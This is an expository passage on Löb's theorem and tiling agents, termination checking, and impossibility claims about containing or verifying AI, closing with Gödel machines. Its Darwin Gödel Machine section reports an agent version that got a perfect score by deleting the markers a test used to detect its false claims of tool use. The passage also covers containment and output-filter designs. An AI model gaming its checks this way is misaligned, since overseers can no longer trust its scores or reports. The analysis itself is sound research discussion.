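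The other construction adds to T a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. It also adds an axiom that if κ > 0 and the enlarged theory proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1) is true. The enlarged theory is consistent if T is true of the natural numbers. The new axiom is trivially true when κ = 0. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ = n. Then the theorems are also true when κ = n, so A(n) is true whenever the theory proves A(κ). This is exactly what the new axiom requires when κ = n + 1, so the axioms are true for that value too. By induction, they are true for every value of κ.

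Suppose an agent's goal is for nothing to go wrong in the next κ steps. Its successor starts one step later and acts only on a proof that nothing will go wrong in the κ steps after that. The agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong in the first κ − 1 of those steps, which together with its own step make up the κ steps in its goal. It can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and rule. We can see from outside that κ may be as large as we like, but this reasoning never lets an agent prove that nothing will ever go wrong.

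Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered neither construction as a design for a real agent. Weaver calls them clever but thinks they have a nonstandard flavour, which is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own proposal changes the rule for action. He adds to arithmetic the predicate "assertible", which applies to a sentence that has a perfect rational justification. One may infer from A that A is assertible, but the axioms do not include the converse, "if A is assertible, then A". They also omit the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain the new predicate.

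Both omissions are necessary. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". Assuming L, we can infer that L is assertible and that it is not, so L is false. Adding "if L is assertible, then L" would let us infer that L is not assertible, which is L, a contradiction. Adding excluded middle instead would let us prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Weaver's system starts from a theory S that extends PA. One of the system's axioms states that its other axioms are assertible. The system uses induction on the lines of a proof to prove a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its consistency is assertible, though by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its consistency outright. If the axioms of S are true, the system does not prove any false arithmetical sentence or prove that any such sentence is assertible.

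Under Weaver's rule, if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". The assistant's report that A is provable is then enough to permit the action, because a provable sentence is assertible. A simpler rule would let "A is provable" permit the action directly, but it would fail when the agent needs "for every n, A(n)" and can prove only "for every n, A(n) is provable". Artemov's selector proofs leave the same gap. Weaver's axioms close it because they imply that if every A(n) is assertible, so is "for every n, A(n)".

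The agent's safety now depends on S being true, not just consistent. If S is PA plus the negation of Con(PA), Weaver's system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence is then assertible, so the rule permits every action. The agent cannot rule this out within the system, because a proof of "if 0 = 1 is assertible, then 0 = 1" would let it prove the system's consistency.

The rule works for successors that only prove theorems. For successors that act, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. Agent i acts when it can prove that its action makes G assertible κᵢ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …"). Trusting a successor's proof adds one layer, which turns κ₂ layers into κ₁. Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of the conditions on these constants, so adding all the conditions is consistent, even though no ordinary numbers satisfy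 all of them. Weaver also suggests an easier solution, letting the second agent think but not act, or forbidding a machine to rewrite certain parts of its code.

### Knowledge without introspection

Philosophers and computer scientists often describe ideal reasoners with logics in which □A means "the agent knows A" or "the agent believes A". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the usual logics satisfy all three derivability conditions. These logics also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, these assumptions lead to a contradiction by Löb's theorem.

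Ahrenbach drops D3, which here means that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. He keeps the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, and uses small counterexamples to show that Löb's theorem does not follow from the remaining axioms.

But those counterexamples contain no self-referential sentences. With such sentences, the knowledge part of his logic is contradictory even without D3. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know λ". If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know λ, which means that λ is true. This proves λ, and in his logic the agent knows whatever is provable. So the agent also knows λ, which is a contradiction.

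The belief part assumes only that beliefs are consistent, and it can avoid the contradiction, as Feferman's provability predicate does. But an agent deciding whether to build a successor needs to know that the successor's conclusions are true, which consistency does not imply.

### Limits on the length of proofs

Real agents can search only for proofs of limited length, and such a limit removes the obstacle in principle. For a fixed limit m, PA proves "if A has a proof of at most m symbols, then A". If there is such a proof, PA proves A. If there is none, PA can verify this by checking every candidate. But the check can take far more than m steps, so an agent would have to do more work than the successor whose proofs it wants to trust.

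In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which shows that a short general argument cannot replace the check. Let A(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose a theory proves, for all large k, "if A(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then A(k)". Then the theory also proves A(k) for all large k. As with the original theorem, the theory can prove such implications uniformly only for statements it proves anyway, so limiting proof length does not by itself remove the obstacle.

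Critch wanted to use the effect to produce cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players are two programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, both programs find a proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate. Critch's version shows that this also works for programs that limit their search for a proof, if the limit is large enough. Ahrenbach regards it as complementary to his own approach.

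### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent could instead settle for a high probability that its successor reasons well. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent tiles.

In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly. They proved that there is an assignment P of probabilities to sentences that respects the laws of logic and, whenever the probability of A lies strictly between a and b, gives probability 1 to the sentence "the probability of A lies strictly between a and b".

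A self-referential sentence shows why this does not lead to a contradiction. Let λ be equivalent to "P(λ) is less than 1/2". If P(λ) were less than 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, so P(λ) would be 1. If P(λ) were more than 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, so P(λ) would be 0. P(λ) is therefore exactly 1/2. P assigns probability 1 to the value lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 1/2, but it avoids the paradox because it does not assign probability 1 to the value being exactly 1/2.

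No program can compute P, even approximately. If PA has probability 1, a program that approximated P could separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes, which is impossible because PA is recursively inseparable. The result also did not include a rule for choosing actions. As of 2013, researchers had found no way to build a system that both satisfies a principle of this kind and is certain that it does.

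Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced logical induction, which is computable, in 2016. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day as it searches for proofs. Each probability is like the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The program must set its prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues explain that the usual betting arguments for the laws of probability assume a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence, whereas this criterion considers only strategies that are easy to describe and compute.

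Logical inductors have a self-trust property. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for A today, conditional on its probability for A on some later day being above 90%, is at least about 90%. The error in this bound shrinks to zero as the days pass. The exact theorem concerns sequences of sentences, and the condition "above 90%" takes effect gradually near the boundary because a sharp cutoff would allow self-referential counterexamples.

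This self-trust covers conclusions the inductor has not yet reached, which is the kind of trust a proof-based agent lacks. But it holds only in the limit, and the theorem gives no bound on how long the error takes to become small. Early on, the probabilities can be almost anything. The known general construction is also far too slow to use, and self-trust does not determine what an agent should do.

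### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. They say such an agent tiles if it never strictly prefers to modify itself. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

Ordinary agents may want to modify themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. But before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so the same agent would want to turn itself into one that pays. An updateless agent pays on heads without needing to modify itself.

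In one version of the theory, an agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, this agent cannot gain by modifying itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, since the agent makes all its decisions at once and never has to trust a later decision.

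Another version chooses each action separately, which creates coordination problems. Suppose the agent has to press either a green or a red button on two occasions. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude these cases.

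The main theorem assumes that each modification forces exactly one choice elsewhere, and that the forced choice is not a further modification. The argument then compares modifying with not modifying:

1. Forcing a later choice is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly now and making that choice later without being forced. (Fine-Grained Fairness)
2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of a present and a later action.
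3. If the agent expects its later self to choose its part of the best combination, it estimates the value of doing so as at least the value of that combination. (Faith in Joint Argmax)
4. The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination. (Action Coordination)
5. The agent is certain that its later self will choose the action that looks best. (Knowledge of Decision Procedure)

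The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing its later choice. It does not need to know which action its later self will choose, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle in that sense. But the assumption in step 3 is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they concede that it almost violates the principle. The assumption also gives the agent much of what a proof-based agent would have gotten from the missing reflection principle.

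The result still holds approximately if the assumption is slightly wrong. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if the agent's estimate in step 3 is too low by at most ε, then modifying itself can look better by at most ε. This bound does not guarantee that the error ever disappears.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. The proofs assume that the agent can form expectations about its own expectations. This assumption leads back to the problem Christiano and his co-authors studied. Logical induction helps with this problem, but it does not yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. Demski and Martín Soto had tried to add the missing conditions in 2023 but did not obtain a tiling theorem.

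### Whether the obstacle matters for systems that learn

Readers of the 2013 paper disagreed about its relevance. Some doubted that the difficulty would arise in practice, because real agents would probably not act on formal proofs. Learning already changes a system all the time, and evolution produced humans, who revise their own thinking without proving that their reasoning is sound. These readers saw the proof-based agent as one of many possible models of self-modification, and saw no particular reason to expect future systems to resemble it.

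Defenders replied that the obstacle was a precise example of something that goes wrong when standard theories are applied to agents that reason about themselves. They said they saw it as a place to start and had not claimed it would prevent anyone from building AI. They also argued that evolution did not have to solve the problem with high reliability. A system that modifies itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error each time, would make about a thousand serious errors on average. Replacing proofs with probabilities weakens the impossibility arguments but does not show that a stable design exists.

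The defenders are right that removing an obstacle does not show that a design works. The 2025 theorem, for example, establishes trust only by assuming something close to it. But their point about reliability does not depend on Löb's theorem, because it applies to any system that changes itself many times and would still apply if theories could prove their own soundness. Some tiling researchers have since lost interest in proof-based agents and prefer the probabilistic approach.

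*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It accepts that the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and its design for self-improvement requires only approximate trust over a bounded period. Such designs do not need a proof of soundness, but they need other evidence that the successor can be trusted.

Löb's theorem shows that T cannot prove the missing premise in step 3 unless it already proves the conclusion. This holds for any consistent theory that meets the derivability conditions, no matter how intelligent the agent using it is. The rest of the obstacle comes from the model, which requires the agent to justify every action, including building a successor, with a proof in its own theory that the action achieves its goal.

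Designers who trust T could add an exception to that rule, letting the agent build any successor that T proves will follow the same rule, including the exception. The successor could then be much faster than the agent, and neither would need to prove that T is sound. If T proves only truths, every ordinary action that an agent in the chain takes will achieve the goal. But the agents might keep building successors while the reservoir overflows, which is the procrastination paradox again. The designers would also have to vouch for T themselves, and the exception would not cover a successor that uses a stronger theory.

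Löb's theorem does not imply that a system that learns from data and never consults a proof must distrust its successors, but that is not a reason to trust them.

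## Designing systems under proven limits

The Löbian obstacle came partly from a theorem and partly from a rule the agent's designers chose. Many limits that engineers meet have the same two sources. Turing's theorem rules out a termination checker that accepts every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A checker can have any two of these properties without the third, so designers have to decide which one to give up and what they will lose by doing so.

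### Two loops

Suppose a checker has to determine whether each of these loops stops for every whole number x:

```
while x > 0:  replace x by x - 1
while x > 1:  replace x by x/2 if x is even, and by 3x + 1 if x is odd
```

The countdown is easy because it has a ranking function, a whole-number quantity that is positive before every round of the loop and falls by at least one in each. Here that quantity is x, so the loop runs at most x times. *KoAT* (Lommen, Meyer and Giesl, 2026) describes a tool that searches for ranking functions among linear expressions in a program's variables.

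KoAT can also handle some loops for which this search fails. One of them doubles x and triples y while x is greater than y and y is positive. After n rounds, x has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ and y by a factor of 3ⁿ, so y eventually overtakes x and the loop stops. Starting from x = 1000 and y = 1, this takes 18 rounds.

In the second loop, the Collatz loop, x is not a ranking function because it can rise. Starting from 27, x climbs to 9,232, and the loop stops after 111 rounds. If the loop stops for every starting value, the number of rounds remaining is a ranking function. But proving that this number is always finite means proving the Collatz conjecture. Computers have tested all starting values up to more than 10²⁰ without finding an exception, but infinitely many values remain untested.

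Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, so Turing's theorem does not explain why we still don't know whether the Collatz loop stops for every starting value. That single question has one right answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" decides it, though we don't know which.

### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

Suppose a checker always finishes and is never wrong, but may answer "unknown" as well as "halts" or "runs forever". Consider a version of Turing's program D that does the opposite of what the checker predicts about it, and halts if the answer is "unknown". Either definite answer would be wrong, so the checker answers "unknown" and the program halts. We have proved that the program halts, but the checker cannot determine this. Adding this program to the checker as a special case gives a new checker, which misses another program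 of the same kind.

The practical effect of these limits depends on how many ordinary programs get no verdict. Competitions between termination provers give some idea of that number. Many of their problems are term rewriting systems, which are lists of rules for replacing expressions, such as "replace x + 0 by x". *Semantic Path Orders are Generalized Weighted Path Orders* (2026) compares the two best tools from the standard category of the 2026 Termination Competition. With one minute per system, AProVE proved that 1,036 systems terminate and NaTT proved it for 888. AProVE did not solve a system that the paper's first author had designed as a secret problem for the competition. Only Mint, a tool by the same researchers, solved it.

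An "unknown" can also be temporary. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reports that a single tool, MnM, found 131 new proofs in the standard category of string rewriting, on a set of problems from the previous year.

Researchers collect these problems to test the tools, so the counts do not give a success rate for everyday software. SV-COMP, a yearly competition for program checkers, uses programs in C and Java. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports that the competition evaluated 62 tools on 33,353 tasks with C programs, covering six properties that include termination. SV-COMP (2026) ranks PROTON first for termination, followed by UAutomizer and AProVE. The competition's long-standing scoring scheme favours caution. A tool gains 2 points for a confirmed proof that a program is correct, gains nothing for answering "unknown", and loses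 32 points for calling an incorrect program correct.

### Restricted languages

A checker can instead accept only some programs. KoAT includes a method for loops whose variables do not depend on one another in a circle and in which no variable appears nonlinearly in its own update, so x may become 2x + y² but not x². If all the arithmetic is linear, this method always determines whether the loop stops.

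Of the 1,511 loops that Lommen and colleagues cite from a standard set of test problems, only 26 had circular dependencies. This suggests that the first condition excludes few loops, at least among test problems. But real programs combine many loops, and KoAT has to analyse them piece by piece, using ranking functions where the complete method does not apply, so it can still fail to produce an answer.

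Every program in a total language such as System T terminates, but some computable functions cannot be written in it, and other questions about its programs remain undecidable.

### Programs that come with proofs

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, the supplier of a program must find a proof that the program obeys a fixed safety policy and send the two together. The user's computer checks the proof before running the program. This check always finishes, and the proof checker can be much simpler than the tool that found the proof. However, users must reject a safe program if nobody has found a proof for it.

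Results from the 2026 Termination Competition show why independent checks are useful. Jörg Endrullis contributed 16 new rewriting systems that can run forever, and Frohn reports that AProVE produced a faulty proof that one of them terminates. In the standard category of string rewriting, many certificates failed the check, possibly because the competition's software had stopped a tool before it finished writing its output.

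Published bounds can be wrong too. For the loop that doubles x and triples y, Lommen and colleagues give an upper limit of log₂(x) + 2 rounds. For x = 1000 this is about 12, but the loop runs 18 times if y starts at 1. The loop does terminate, and the correct limit also grows with the logarithm of x. However, a proof checker would not have accepted the published formula.

Proofs about large programs take a lot of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. This implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it finishes. The code has about 8,700 lines, and the proof has about 200,000. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. It also assumed that the compiler, the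 hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides such properties for every C program, but the seL4 team only had to prove them for one.

### Bounded time and memory

If a program is limited to a fixed number of steps on a given input, a checker can determine what it does on that input by running it. But the limit changes the program. A Collatz loop limited to 1,000 rounds always stops, but it may stop before reaching 1, and the rest of the system has to handle that case.

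Limits on memory and input length make it possible in principle to check every case, but checking all 80-bit inputs at a billion per second would take about 38 million years. Practical tools therefore treat many cases together, which works well for some systems and poorly for others.

### Containing a superintelligence

Several papers apply the same theorems to artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. The proof follows the pattern of Rice's theorem. A program that runs another program and then does something harmful does harm exactly when the other program halts, so an algorithm that could always predict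 harm could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proof covers every possible program, but engineers only need to contain the ones they build. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore also assume that the superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, receives arbitrary inputs, and has a language that includes an operation that harms humans. Under these assumptions, the question is undecidable even for one fixed machine, because its inputs can encode any program.

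Designers can prevent some harms by removing the operations that cause them. Web browsers run scripts from strangers, and no algorithm can predict what every script will do. But a browser can prevent all scripts from reading a user's files by giving them no operation that does so. Its designers then have to verify the barrier instead of the scripts. This only works for harms that designers can link to particular operations. A machine can use the same channel to give good advice or to persuade someone to do something dangerous, so removing the channel would prevent both.

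The definition of containment also matters because it requires a control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. Without the second requirement, a controller could block every action it cannot prove harmless. If its proofs were correct, it would never permit harm, though it would also block some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, but they do not consider that all the errors could be false alarms.

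One argument against relying on verification methods for restricted classes of programs is that engineers would write a superintelligence in a Turing-complete language, which can express every computable function. But C is Turing-complete too, and that did not prevent the proof about seL4. Verification faces other obstacles that do not follow from Turing's theorem. Nobody has a precise specification of "harms humans" to use in a proof, which is a more serious problem than the choice of language. Modern AI systems are also much larger than seL4, and they learn most of their behaviour.

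*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier version of the paper from 2016, illustrated the difficulty with about 40 five-state Turing machines whose behaviour nobody had settled. The proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value has since settled all of them, although halting remains undecidable for Turing machines in general.

Other papers draw conclusions about each system from the fact that no method works for every program. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, argues that because of the halting problem, machines that infer moral principles from the bottom up cannot reason morally as humans do. But no one has shown that humans can solve the halting problem. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably, yet a computer that could run any program is perfectly predictable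 if it only ever adds two numbers.

### A survey of impossibility results

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty impossibility claims and records which ones have proofs. Its comments on the claims from AI safety often identify the assumption each claim depends on.

| Claim about advanced AI | What the claim relies on | Must a real design satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
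| Nobody can recognise a harmful intention in advance | Rice's theorem, so one method must work for all programs | No, one method for the system at hand is enough |
| Humans cannot control it | Literal obedience to every order, including paradoxical ones such as "disobey this order" | No, a system may refuse such orders |
| Nobody can predict its actions | Prediction must be exact and consistent, and the proof leaves "superhuman" undefined | No, predicting the dangerous outcomes may be enough |
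| It cannot explain its decisions | An explanation must be a proof and completely accurate | No, people often act on less |
| Nobody can switch it off | Special conditions; the survey marks the claim as unproved | No, results in both directions exist |

Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof about control applies equally to controlling a human being or oneself. They take this as a sign that researchers need a better definition of control.

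The results based on deduction rule out a method that provides a 100% guarantee of security for every secure system. The survey's conclusion that they rule out all such guarantees is too strong. The proof about seL4 is a guarantee for a single system, and it is as reliable as its assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

### Building from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model behaves as intended, but they emphasise that this limit concerns arbitrary models. Designers could start from a few parts with proved properties and combine them only in ways that preserve these properties. A neural network without loops, for example, always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations.

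Whether checking each part of a system separately is enough depends on the property. If every step in a finite sequence halts, the whole sequence halts. But a part that reads private files and a part that sends messages can each be harmless alone and leak the files when combined.

Melo and colleagues also propose a filter. A judge function examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system substitutes a harmless output. If the model and the judge always halt, every output that leaves the system has the judge's approval. The filter slows the system and makes some answers less useful. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge. An agent that calls the model repeatedly also needs a limit on its total number of steps. Even then, a judge that examines outputs one at a time could miss harm that arises only from several of them together.

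Melo and colleagues go too far in claiming that a guarantee of halting also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This is true if inputs have a maximum length, because a checker can try them all. It is false for unlimited inputs, since no algorithm can decide which programs in a language like System T always output 0. Even for bounded inputs, the check may be infeasible. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable bound, but that is the number of cases in the 38-million-year check above.

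Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness does not solve the problem. An algorithm can check one fixed finite system, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every property, whether it holds in all finite systems. Designers who build one system, or a family of systems with a known maximum size, do not need such an algorithm.

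Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that modify themselves. For certain modification rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves the program's safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But the theorem covers all programs to which the rule might apply, so it doesn't rule out settling the question for the particular program a designer starts with.

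A small example shows that the conclusion is false. Let the safety property be "halts on every input and never outputs 0", and let the modification rule add 1 to every output, except that it turns an output of 1 into 0. This rule satisfies the conditions of the theorem, and it makes the program that always outputs 1 unsafe. But if we start from the program that always outputs 2, its successors always output 3, then 4, then 5. The behaviour changes at every step, yet we can easily prove that every successor is safe. Designers can also choose the rule, for instance by allowing only modifications that come with a checked proof of safety.

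The paper also argues that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises. Proof checkers are an exception, because a small program can check proofs that a much more capable one has found.

### Whether language models must hallucinate

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) formally define hallucination as a disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the right answers. They prove that no model can learn all computable functions, and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

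In a simplified version of the argument, a model answers every question, and the right answer to each is defined as the model's answer with one letter added. The function that gives these right answers is computable, and the model is wrong every time. The theorem covers all computable functions, including ones constructed to contradict the model. The right answers to real questions do not usually depend on the model's output.

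A real model also does not have to answer every question. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from the right answer, even though it says nothing false about the question. Adam Kalai and three co-authors pointed out in 2025 that a system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would leave most questions unanswered.

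*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but denies that it explains the errors of real models. Questions are finite strings, so under any fixed probability distribution, some finite set of questions accounts for at least 99.9% of the probability. A model that answers all of these correctly is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, even if it is wrong about infinitely many others. The finite set may still be much too large to learn, and the distribution can change when people start to use the model. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) instead bases its claim on the assumption that models will be used in situations their training did not cover. This problem comes from learning from limited experience and would exist even if every function were computable.

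*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from Xu's theorem that models need external help, such as retrieving documents or human review, because they cannot eliminate their own hallucinations. But a model combined with a retrieval program is still a computable system, so the theorem applies to it too. Retrieval may well reduce errors, but the reasons for using it have to come from experiments.

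### Two Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 as a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. According to *Gödel Machines*, its initial code includes axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and a utility function, which measures success. The code also includes a program that searches for a proof that some rewrite of the code is useful. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite. The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than searching further for alternatives, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

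This optimality is relative to the axioms. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* claims that if there is no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. That is true only of humans who require a proof from the same axioms. Others could find a useful rewrite by testing it, even if its usefulness can't be proved from those axioms. The Löbian obstacle can also arise if a rewrite replaces the proof search with another that relies on the same theory.

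*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that uses tests where Schmidhuber's machine requires proofs. Coding agents based on language models modify their own code, and the system runs each new version on programming benchmarks. It keeps working versions in an archive and chooses the parents of later versions from it. Parents do not have to be the best versions, because a mediocre one may lead to a better one. The agents' score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

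Replacing proofs with benchmark scores removes the guarantee that each change is beneficial. If the axioms are true, a proof of higher expected utility covers everything the axioms describe, including later self-modifications. A benchmark score shows only how a version performed on particular tasks. Choosing the version with the highest score also exaggerates progress. Suppose 100 versions are equally good and each solves any given task with probability 1/2. On a test with 60 tasks, the highest-scoring version will typically solve about 39, although it would average 30 on 60 new tasks.

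A version can also raise its score by interfering with the test. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the agents to stop falsely claiming they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims.

The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the researchers kept control of at least this part of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how well a version's descendants perform. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let agents edit the procedure that modifies them. This makes the search more flexible but leaves fewer safeguards that the agents cannot change.

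Designers could require a checked proof that a change does not give the agent access to the test software, and use benchmarks to judge whether the change is an improvement. Proving that the change gives no such access is more realistic than proving that it is beneficial overall, because the claim is much narrower.

### Choices and their prices

Designers can mistakenly treat a limit as fixed when it depends on a choice, such as the requirement that a controller permit every harmless action. They can also wrongly assume that relaxing a requirement has no drawbacks, for example by expecting a system that always halts to be easy to check in every other respect. The table lists the main choices and the drawbacks of each.

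| Limit | What a designer can change | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm decides halting, or any other nontrivial behaviour, for all programs | Allow the answer "unknown" | Some correct programs get no verdict |
| | Restrict the language | Some programs become impossible to write, and other questions may stay undecidable |
| | Require a proof with each program | Someone has to find the proof, and users must reject safe programs without one |
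| | Bound time, memory and inputs | Checking every case can be infeasible, and time limits interrupt slow but correct runs |
| Consistent, effectively axiomatized theories that contain Q are incomplete | Use a weaker, complete theory such as Presburger arithmetic | It cannot express most of number theory, and deciding its sentences can take doubly exponential time |
| A theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency | Prove it in another theory | Users have to trust the other theory |
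| A proof-based agent cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory | Use a weaker theory for the successor, or accept evidence other than proof | The successor can prove less, or the agent loses certainty |
| Finding short proofs is infeasible in the worst case if P ≠ NP | Use methods that work on typical problems | Some problems with short proofs remain unsolved |
| A model that answers every question is wrong for some computable function | Let the model abstain, or limit its subject | It answers fewer questions |
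| A Gödel machine misses useful changes that it cannot prove useful | Accept changes that pass tests | A change may do harm outside the tests |
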